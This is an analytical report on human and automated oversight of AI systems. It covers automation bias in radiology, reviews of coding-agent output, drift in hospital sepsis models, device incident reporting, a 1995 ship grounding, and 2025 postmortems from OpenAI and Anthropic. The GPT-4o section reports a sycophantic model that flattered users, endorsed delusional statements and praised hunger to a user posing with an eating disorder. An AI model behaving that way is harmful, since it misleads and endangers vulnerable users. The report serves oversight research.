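Automation bias occurs when a person looks at the case but still follows a recommendation that the other evidence contradicts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. The review warns against applying these numbers to clinical practice because the AI was simulated.

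A larger experiment used a real system for detecting torn knee ligaments, with 200 cases from Peking University Third Hospital. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read all 200 MRI scans twice, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without, at least 14 days apart. With the AI's help, clinicians still made 290 errors. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the same clinician had been right without it, which the researchers classed as automation bias.

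The AI raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, reducing errors from more than 1,000 to 290. It corrected 833 mistakes and appeared to cause 132.

Even the 132 may be too high, because clinicians also change their answers unprompted. When both the AI and the unaided clinician had been wrong, the clinician switched to the right answer in the assisted round more than a third of the time, against the AI's advice. So some changes from right to wrong on difficult scans would probably have happened anyway. Still, when the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone, the clinician gave a wrong answer in the assisted round about a quarter of the time. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

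### Programmers reviewing a coding agent

In medicine, a reviewer can compare an AI's recommendation with a scan, but when an AI agent does the work itself, the reviewer has to judge a finished product. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a defect that made an automatic check fail in two, and contained a "silent" defect that passed the check in the other two. Participants were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

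Of 71 silent defects with a usable result, participants fixed 28, or 39%. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Hardly anyone had simply skipped the review. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check, such as running the code again or asking the agent to look for mistakes. Most of the failures happened later in the process:

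- In 40 cases, participants tested a risk that was specific to the task.
- In 35 of these, the test produced evidence that could have revealed the defect.
- In 30, participants understood that evidence, and in 26 they went on to fix the code. Two more defects were fixed in other ways.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A reviewer has to suspect a particular fault before thinking of that test.

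Programming experience helped, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents did not. The share of defects fixed also ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the overall rate of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose.

The study also offers some evidence that a single correct output is enough to put reviewers at ease again after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

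### Remedies: what researchers have measured

**Breaks and rotation.** The evidence for breaks is old but direct. Besides Mackworth's results, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating people who supervise AI agents between tasks, training them to recognise fatigue, and building deliberate pauses into the agent's work. It is a position paper and does not measure the effect of these proposals. Rotation also has a drawback for detecting drift, because a recruiter who takes over in June, though fresh, has never seen how the tool behaved in January.

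**Warnings.** Article 14 of the AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, so a written warning is the obvious first step, but results are mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, a 2026 study, reports a benefit, but the warning in the Paderborn experiments gave no clear protection. The clinicians in the knee study had seen examples of wrong diagnoses and been told not to rely on the AI completely, yet many still followed it when it was wrong. Since every clinician received this training, the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

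**Feedback and practice.** Halfway through their six tasks, the programmers learned how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this and 51% after. They chose better tests and interpreted the results better, but did not check more often. Practice might explain part of the gain, because every programmer received the feedback. Their confidence in the code hardly changed.

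*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do better when they form their own opinion before they see the AI's, as many researchers have recommended. In the study, 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI that became less and less accurate. Those who judged first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last ten cases, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. Those who judged first had been more accurate before they saw the AI's answer than after. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that these participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

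A different design might do better. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that gives a recommendation with "hypothesis-driven" AI, which helps people weigh the evidence for possible answers. Hypothesis-driven AI left people's thresholds close to where they were without AI.

**Withholding doubtful recommendations.** The researchers in the knee study identified a range of AI outputs that misled clinicians more often than they corrected them, and estimated that hiding these would cut automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated this by substituting each clinician's unaided answer, without rerunning the experiment. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaboration* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores the same strategy, using a second model to decide which predictions to hide. If the AI drifts, a rule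 learned from last year's errors may not detect this year's, a weakness shared by monitors that work without labels.

**Planted errors.** Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they find. A company could likewise plant errors in AI outputs, as long as it removes them before they affect anyone. The disc experiment suggests that people would then catch more real errors but also raise more false alarms. None of the AI studies above tested this remedy. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the effect of a visible failure was short-lived, which implies that a company would have to plant errors often.

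Planting errors would also test the overseers. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which take a lot of resources. An experiment with five planted errors a month would need few resources. After a year, the company would know its recruiter's catch rate to within about 13 percentage points.

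Companies can log review times and override rates without any extra work from reviewers. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so a long review may be the result of finding an error as well as the reason for it. Reviews of a few seconds are still a bad sign. Heart rate and the amount of typing and mouse movement did not distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

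An override rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the reviewer as well as the system. Suppose a tool's error rate rises from 5% to 10% while a recruiter, under more pressure, catches 20% of errors instead of 40%. The recruiter corrects 2% of outputs in both periods, so the override rate stays the same. Planted errors would reveal the fall in the recruiter's catch rate, so the two measures work best together.

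### From single errors to drift

Nearly all of these experiments tested whether a person notices one wrong output, which is a different task from noticing a trend. But a trend in errors is visible only if someone records the errors, and incomplete records delay its detection. By the sample-size formula used earlier, telling a 10% error rate from a 5% one takes about 150 fully checked cases. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the company has to tell a 4% rate from a 2% one, which takes about 390 cases, and it also has to assume that the catch rate stayed constant.

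People also don't necessarily infer from individual errors that a system has become less reliable. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the AI went from 90% accurate to always wrong within 40 cases. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

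The ranking tool is a harder case because the recruiter has no earlier score for the same woman to use as a standard of fairness. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to both inaccurate and unfair outputs, and point out that a reviewer needs such a standard before judging whether an output is unfair.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how little a recruiter can learn from a single score. Women's scores have a standard deviation of 15. For a recruiter who looks only at the scores, the half-point shift after the first month corresponds to a d′ of 0.03, which is practically guessing. After a year the shift is six points and d′ is 0.4. With a neutral threshold, the recruiter would then object to 58% of the lowered scores, but would also have objected to 42% of the original ones. If the recruiter also reads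 the application and can predict a fair score with an error whose standard deviation is eight points, d′ rises to 0.75 and the figures become 65% and 35%. More breaks or a sterner warning would not change this much, because they affect attention and willingness to report but don't give the recruiter more evidence. Showing the recruiter equally qualified men and women side by side would provide more evidence.

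## What happened to hospital models and medical devices after deployment

Hospital staff can notice that a model has changed more easily than recruiters can. Nurses and doctors see the patient as well as the score, many outcomes become known within days or weeks, and electronic records store both scores and outcomes. People have also monitored deployed predictive models for longer in medicine than in any other field, so medicine offers the best field evidence on whether people catch drift.

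### A sepsis alert that sounded too often

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors need to treat it quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. The University of Michigan's hospital was using it when COVID-19 arrived.

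Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital's committee for clinical AI, which one of them chairs, switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. The pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a form of concept drift, and the mix of patients had also changed.

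Nurses raised the problem by reporting that the model was alerting too often. The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, according to Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and lined up the figures by the date of the first COVID-19 case:

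| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first case | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| First | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Second | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Third | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Fourth | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Fifth | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

If Michigan followed this pattern, its nurses reacted almost as soon as the number of alerts rose noticeably. That number barely changed in the first two weeks, because the hospitals were emptying, and jumped only in the fourth. A chart of the share of patients with an alert would have shown the change about a week earlier. By the third week that share was 15% instead of 9%, a difference that would rarely occur by chance at a hospital of average size for the study, even in a single day's figures.

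Neither the complaints nor a chart could prove that the model had become less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The committee acted without waiting for proof, much as deployers are expected to do under Article 26(5) of the AI Act.

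The change was unusually easy to notice. It was large and fast, everyone in the hospital knew about the pandemic, and every extra alert interrupted someone. A committee also had the power to stop the model. If the model had instead begun to miss more patients, there would have been no extra alerts to prompt complaints.

Finlayson and colleagues call the case "an extreme example" and list subtler causes of drift, such as a software update that changes how a hospital's records define a variable, a switch to new diagnostic codes, or a new version of a blood test. They want clinicians to flag models that begin to over- or underpredict risk, and a governance committee to track accuracy and changes in the data. This division of work is sensible, but they give no evidence that clinicians can notice small changes, and the experiments on declining aids suggest that many would miss them.

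Slow drift in a sepsis model can be very hard to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) took a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 consecutive admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period. If the decline was steady, it added less than one false alarm per 100 admissions each year. Staff turnover alone would make it hard for anyone on the ward to remember the model's earlier performance.

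### A model that was weak before the pandemic

A year after the shutdown, researchers at Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which tested the same model on records of 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

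Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, while the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Those records end months before the first COVID-19 patient, so the pandemic cannot explain the result. The model was already weak at Michigan, rather than having drifted from good to bad, while hundreds of US hospitals were adopting or using it. The surge in alerts in 2020 prompted action within weeks, but establishing how many patients the model had been missing took a study of tens of thousands of hospital stays.

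Much of the gap between the two AUC figures comes from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on such labels by flagging cases doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

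A hospital that found an AUC of 0.63 and compared it with the developer's figure would conclude that the model had declined, even though the two numbers measure different things. A deployer that relied on the accuracy declared under the AI Act could make the same mistake. A safer baseline for measuring drift is the model's performance on the deployer's own cases, judged against the deployer's own labels, in the first months of use.

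Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original in all four. Most alerts would still be false, because with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

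The data came from the period straight after each site adopted the new version, so they are too early to establish whether its performance lasts. They do show that each site needs its own baseline. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Results also depend on the counting method. Michigan's AUC was 0.82 when the researchers counted each hospital visit once, but 0.75 when they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours. A hospital that changed its method between two checks could mistake the effect of that change for a decline in performance, or miss a real decline because of it.

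The original model stayed in use. Michigan evidently switched it back on after 2020, because all four health systems used it for live alerts until they adopted the second version, which Michigan did in November 2024. In August 2025, four years after the critical validation, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the original model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The problem extends beyond sepsis, since *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that several of Epic's models performed worse, and varied more, in outside tests than in Epic's own.

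### Drift monitors on real hospital data

Software might detect drift that busy staff overlook. Two Canadian studies tested this by replaying years of hospital records through drift monitors. These monitors do not use labels, so they cannot detect concept drift that occurs without a change in the input data.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. A model checked each image for 14 findings. The researchers took the correct answers from a program that reads radiologists' written reports.

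The monitor reduced each X-ray to a list of numbers, added the model's 14 outputs, and compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one. To test whether the two groups differed by more than chance, it shuffled the images between them many times and checked how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones.

When the first wave of COVID-19 arrived, the model's average AUC stayed roughly level, but the monitor raised an alarm after a delay. It raised another when the wave ended. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect a change in the data.

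They are right about that, but if performance really did hold up, the alarm correctly detected a change in the patients without signalling any harm to them. A hospital that pulled the model in response would have lost a tool that still worked. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) builds on this study and examines what action is justified when monitors disagree.

There are two reasons not to dismiss the alarm. An average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them, and Kore and colleagues found that scores for single findings were more sensitive to changes in the data, though also noisier. The cases used to measure performance can also stop matching the hospital's current patients. Suppose a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once its patient mix, and the model is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If the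 mix reverses and the hospital keeps checking the same numbers of each, the measured rate stays at 9.2% while the real one rises to 18.8%. Kore and colleagues give a similar example. A monitor of the inputs would detect the change in patient mix.

The monitor's sensitivity depended on who the new patients were. The researchers created artificial changes by replacing part of a set of 4,000 images. Replacing 5% with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65 and 40% for men. Replacing 40% with images of men would make an evenly split set 70% male. With sets of 500 images, the monitor never detected the extra men. The Mississauga hospitals produced about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, so a hospital a tenth of their size would need most of a year to collect a set of 4,000.

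The design is also better suited to detecting sudden change than slow change, because the COVID-19 experiment compared images with those from a month or two earlier. This is why the end of the wave counted as a second drift.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in and around Toronto. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020. They also ran separate experiments on particular changes, some of them from earlier years.

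Comparing the whole period with the years before it did not reveal the pandemic, because the long window diluted a short, sharp change. The change appeared only in an analysis that moved through the data 14 days at a time, which placed it in April 2020, the month Michigan's committee switched off its sepsis alert.

The apparent importance of a change did not always match its effect. Finlayson and colleagues name the arrival of a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, as a typical cause of drift. Two of the Toronto hospitals made that upgrade in 2015, but the monitor found no shift. At another hospital, the monitor did detect a shift when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. The model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and after one of the two changes in ordering it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.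 Staff would have had little reason to connect a change in ordering habits with a mortality score.

Models trained at community hospitals also did worse at academic hospitals, where their AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. Models trained at academic hospitals still worked at community hospitals.

The researchers then let the monitor trigger retraining, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model alone. The paper reports an AUC gain of 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. That is hard to believe. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or lower, which is close to guessing. The improvement itself is more credible than its reported size. The best settings used the latest 60 days of data, partly because labels arrive late even when the outcome is death within two weeks.

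Both studies were simulations on past data, run by researchers who knew when the pandemic began and when the laboratories had changed their tests. No one had to decide at the time whether to act on an alarm. Ordinary variation makes that decision harder. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks in use but varied between 0.66 and 0.74 during that period. Variation of this size would hide a real decline of 0.03 for months.

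A monitor also needs to know which groups to look at. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) warns that the patient characteristics that define an affected group often go unmeasured or unrecognised. For example, an eye-screening model might perform well on a varied test population and then be used mainly in clinics with poor cameras. If nobody records which type of camera took each image, the hospital can't break down the results by camera type.

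### How many hospitals check

The main evidence on everyday practice in the United States comes from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs*. MedTech Dive reported that about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models linked to their electronic records. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals were more likely to check if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models, according to Healthcare Dive.

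*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) added the answers from 2024. That year, 71% of hospitals with such models evaluated all or most of them for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% did so for bias, up from 45%. After deployment, 58% evaluated or monitored their models. This figure probably also counts only hospitals that did so for all or most models, so some of the rest may have monitored a few.

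Practice is improving, but these numbers overstate how well hospitals detect drift. Hospitals reported on themselves, usually through the chief information officer. A hospital that tested a model once, in its first month, could truthfully answer that it had evaluated accuracy. The published figures also omit how often hospitals repeat a check, which labels they use, and what result would make them stop using a model.

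The share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models, however, rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. The AI Act requires deployers to report problems to the provider, which a hospital could hardly do without knowing who developed its model.

AI tools are common in radiology, but *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes their monitoring as frequently manual, reactive and ad hoc, and reliant on user comments, occasional audits and reports of adverse events.

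### What the US device database contains

Adverse event reporting is the oldest part of this system. Makers of medical devices in the US must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. This reporting is the closest existing test of how post-market monitoring might work for AI, although Article 72 also requires active data collection.

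Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE, the FDA's adverse event database, for reports on 823 AI devices that the agency had cleared. They found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of these. A system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples had 319, and a blood glucose monitor with a smartphone app had 275. Babic and colleagues caution that these are not necessarily the worst products, because their makers may report more diligently. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the database because it doesn't record how often people use each device.

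Many reports had little to do with AI. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose monitor, but according to the reports, the device caused neither. One user had put in an expired test strip. In another case, a heart scan analysis came back negative for a patient who later needed urgent treatment, and the company traced the error to a human analyst.

None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. Missing dates make drift especially hard to find, because nobody can reconstruct a trend from undated events.

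Better forms would help only so much, because an incident report describes one event and drift shows up only across many. Babic and colleagues illustrate this with a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be working perfectly, since one in five such patients should be. If it gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly miscalibrated. But none of the 70 healthy patients' cases is an incident by itself, and a doctor who sees only a few of them has nothing to report.

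Reports of malfunctions are easier to interpret than reports of wrong predictions. Two reports in the database concerned a remote heart monitoring platform that had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Both users knew what should have happened and saw that it had not. One such report is enough to start an investigation, whereas a hundred reports of wrong predictions would mean little without the number of correct predictions.

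Doctors who find a tool useless may also stop looking at it. Babic and colleagues note that uselessness is not normally a reportable problem, so a model could get worse until everyone ignored it, and no report would appear in MAUDE.

Babic and colleagues propose that every three months makers report performance and tell the FDA about any significant changes they have made to the training data and any substantial changes in the conditions of use. This would shift reporting from single events towards aggregate data. It would still depend on what makers know, and Babic and colleagues accept that patient populations can change without the maker's knowledge. The hospital is more likely to know about such changes.

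### Updates that regulators approve in advance

The US has a separate arrangement for changes the maker plans. Since a December 2022 change in the law, a company can include a predetermined change control plan when it asks the FDA to authorise a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application. Under FDA guidance, the plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

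For a chest X-ray model, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the new version does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of test images. A change outside the plan, such as adding a new diagnosis, could require a new application. A company benefits from deciding beforehand which changes are acceptable, both under such a plan and under the exception for learning systems in Article 43(4) of the AI Act.

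A protocol can allow gradual drift if it compares each update only with the previous version. If each update may be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could reduce sensitivity by ten points even though every one passes. Comparing each update with the version the regulator originally authorised would prevent this.

A change control plan does little about the kind of drift that affected the sepsis alert in April 2020, when Epic had not updated anything. When only the patients change, there is no modification to test, so detecting the drift depends on whatever monitoring the company and the hospital have in place. A plan could name a sign of drift that triggers retraining, as in the Toronto study, but somebody would still have to watch for that sign.

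### Drift that nobody found

Published cases of drift in hospitals include only those that somebody noticed. The sepsis alert entered the literature because it annoyed nurses at a university hospital that had its own AI committee and researchers who wrote about it. If a model at a small rural hospital had slowly begun to miss more patients, probably nobody would have complained or written a paper about it. Babic and colleagues compare the problem to crime statistics, which count arrests rather than offences.

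This makes it impossible to calculate a detection rate from field reports. If hospitals have publicly described ten cases of drift, there may have been twelve in total or a thousand. A lack of reports about a device is equally consistent with the device being stable and with nobody monitoring it.

Studies that recheck old models against outcomes, whether or not anybody has complained, avoid part of this bias. The sepsis model from 2008 to 2010 had become less accurate when researchers rechecked it, and so had the surgical pneumonia model that Davis and colleagues followed for a decade. These are strong signs that accuracy can decline slowly. But researchers chose both models because good data existed, and neither study tested whether clinicians would have noticed the decline.

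A regulator or hospital group could get closer to the true rate of drift by auditing a random sample of deployed models. If it checked 30 models thoroughly and found no drift, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten models in use had drifted. The audit would need a record of how each model performed at the start, which many hospitals do not have.

Within a single hospital, the same approach means rechecking cases that nobody has questioned. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers UK hospitals where AI would clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. This would rule out the usual audits, which look for disagreements between readers, and according to the paper, incident reports would probably be too rare to replace them. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal.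 They would need to read about 790 to detect a rise in missed abnormalities from 1% to 2%, by the sample-size formula used earlier. At 100 X-rays a month, that would take eight months.

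## Three incidents in which a change was noticed late or by outsiders

Studies of hospital models measure how much performance changed, but they rarely record what the people on duty saw and why they thought nothing was wrong. Accounts of single incidents can supply those details. US investigators reconstructed how a cruise ship drifted off course in 1995, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each described a change for the worse in their own products in 2025. Only the ship investigation was independent, since the two companies were reporting on themselves.

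### The Royal Majesty, 1995

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The next evening, in good visibility, it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The case is unusually good evidence of how trained people can miss an error that grows a little every hour, although the ship's navigation system was not AI. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, draws on the officers' testimony, the ship's logs and tests of its instruments.

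About an hour after departure, the GPS antenna cable came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known one and the ship's speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot treated these estimates as GPS positions and steered by them, while an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship sideways by an average of half a mile an hour. After 33 hours, the ship was 17 miles off its track.

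There were several signs of the fault. When the receiver lost the satellites, it chirped for one second, then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small characters for the rest of the voyage. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. A printer at the back of the bridge repeatedly logged courses of 197° and 0° while the ship was steering about 336°.

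The autopilot had a louder alarm, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate were more than 200 metres apart. Once the satellite signal was gone, both positions relied on the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost exactly however far the ship drifted.

The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which calculated the ship's position from radio stations on land and was correct where the ship ran aground. The navigator expected it to agree with the GPS to within a mile near Bermuda and about 500 metres near the US coast. Growing at half a mile an hour, the gap between the two positions would have passed two miles after about four hours. If the crew had recorded a comparison on every watch, they would probably have discovered the fault on the first evening.

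Three officers took turns on watch, and the master often telephoned or visited the bridge. Every hour the officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the autopilot's map. A provider that checks the ranking tool against the recruiter's own invitations makes the same mistake. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C twice on the second afternoon and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the ship was roughly 14 miles off course by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

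Earlier GPS failures had usually set off the autopilot's alarm and made the radar map jump about, so the officers wrongly took a quiet alarm and a steady map to mean that all was well. The system had also worked reliably for more than three years, which encourages automation complacency. The autopilot's manual had already described a situation in which "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

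On the last evening, the view from the bridge no longer matched the map. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected the one that marked the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, well to the west, but the glare of the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had because the GPS showed the ship on track. He then acknowledged lookouts' reports of a yellow light, high red lights, and finally blue and white water ahead, but did not act on any of them.

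Outsiders noticed first. Nearly two hours before the grounding, fishermen saw a cruise ship where such ships rarely go, and one boat radioed the ship. The call did not sound urgent and had no effect. The master recognised the danger only when he saw Nantucket on the radar, moments before the ship ran aground. Nobody was hurt, but repairs cost about $2 million and the cruise line lost another $5 million in revenue.

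### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. During part of its training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

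Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. No pre-release test measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and released the new version.

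The user trial had a weakness similar to the ship's alarm. Training had rewarded answers that users rated highly, and such trials rely partly on the same ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial whether or not its advice was good. The experts' judgement was a more independent check, because they were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour.

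After the release, staff monitored usage and feedback for two days. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the change to be subtle, but users noticed and complained. By Sunday 27 April, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about another day, and the episode lasted about five days in total.

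The harm is hard to estimate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, but that figure does not show how many of them received harmful answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model endorsing harmful and delusional statements. Bloomberg reported an exchange, repeated in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines praising hunger. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many people acted on such replies.

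### Three overlapping faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's case was slower and more confusing, because the models had not changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the trouble to faults in the systems that run Claude, the company's family of language models. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error more common, and at its peak on 31 August it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

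A misconfiguration on 25 August made some servers insert stray text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. An update released at about the same time triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from Claude's options.

Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, but none captured the decline users were reporting. According to a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic*, one reason is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, it might write a faulty line of code, see the error message and repair the line. A test that checks only the finished program would record a success, even though a user watching the process would have seen the mistake.

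The small share of affected requests would also have made the routing error hard to measure. Suppose Claude normally fails 10% of test questions, but fails 30% of those sent to the wrong server. With 0.8% of questions misrouted, the overall failure rate rises to 10.16%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting that increase would take about 220,000 questions. With 16% misrouted, the rate rises to 13.2%, and detecting the increase would take only about 590. Even a large test would miss the error if its questions never passed through the faulty routing, and Anthropic was not yet running its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

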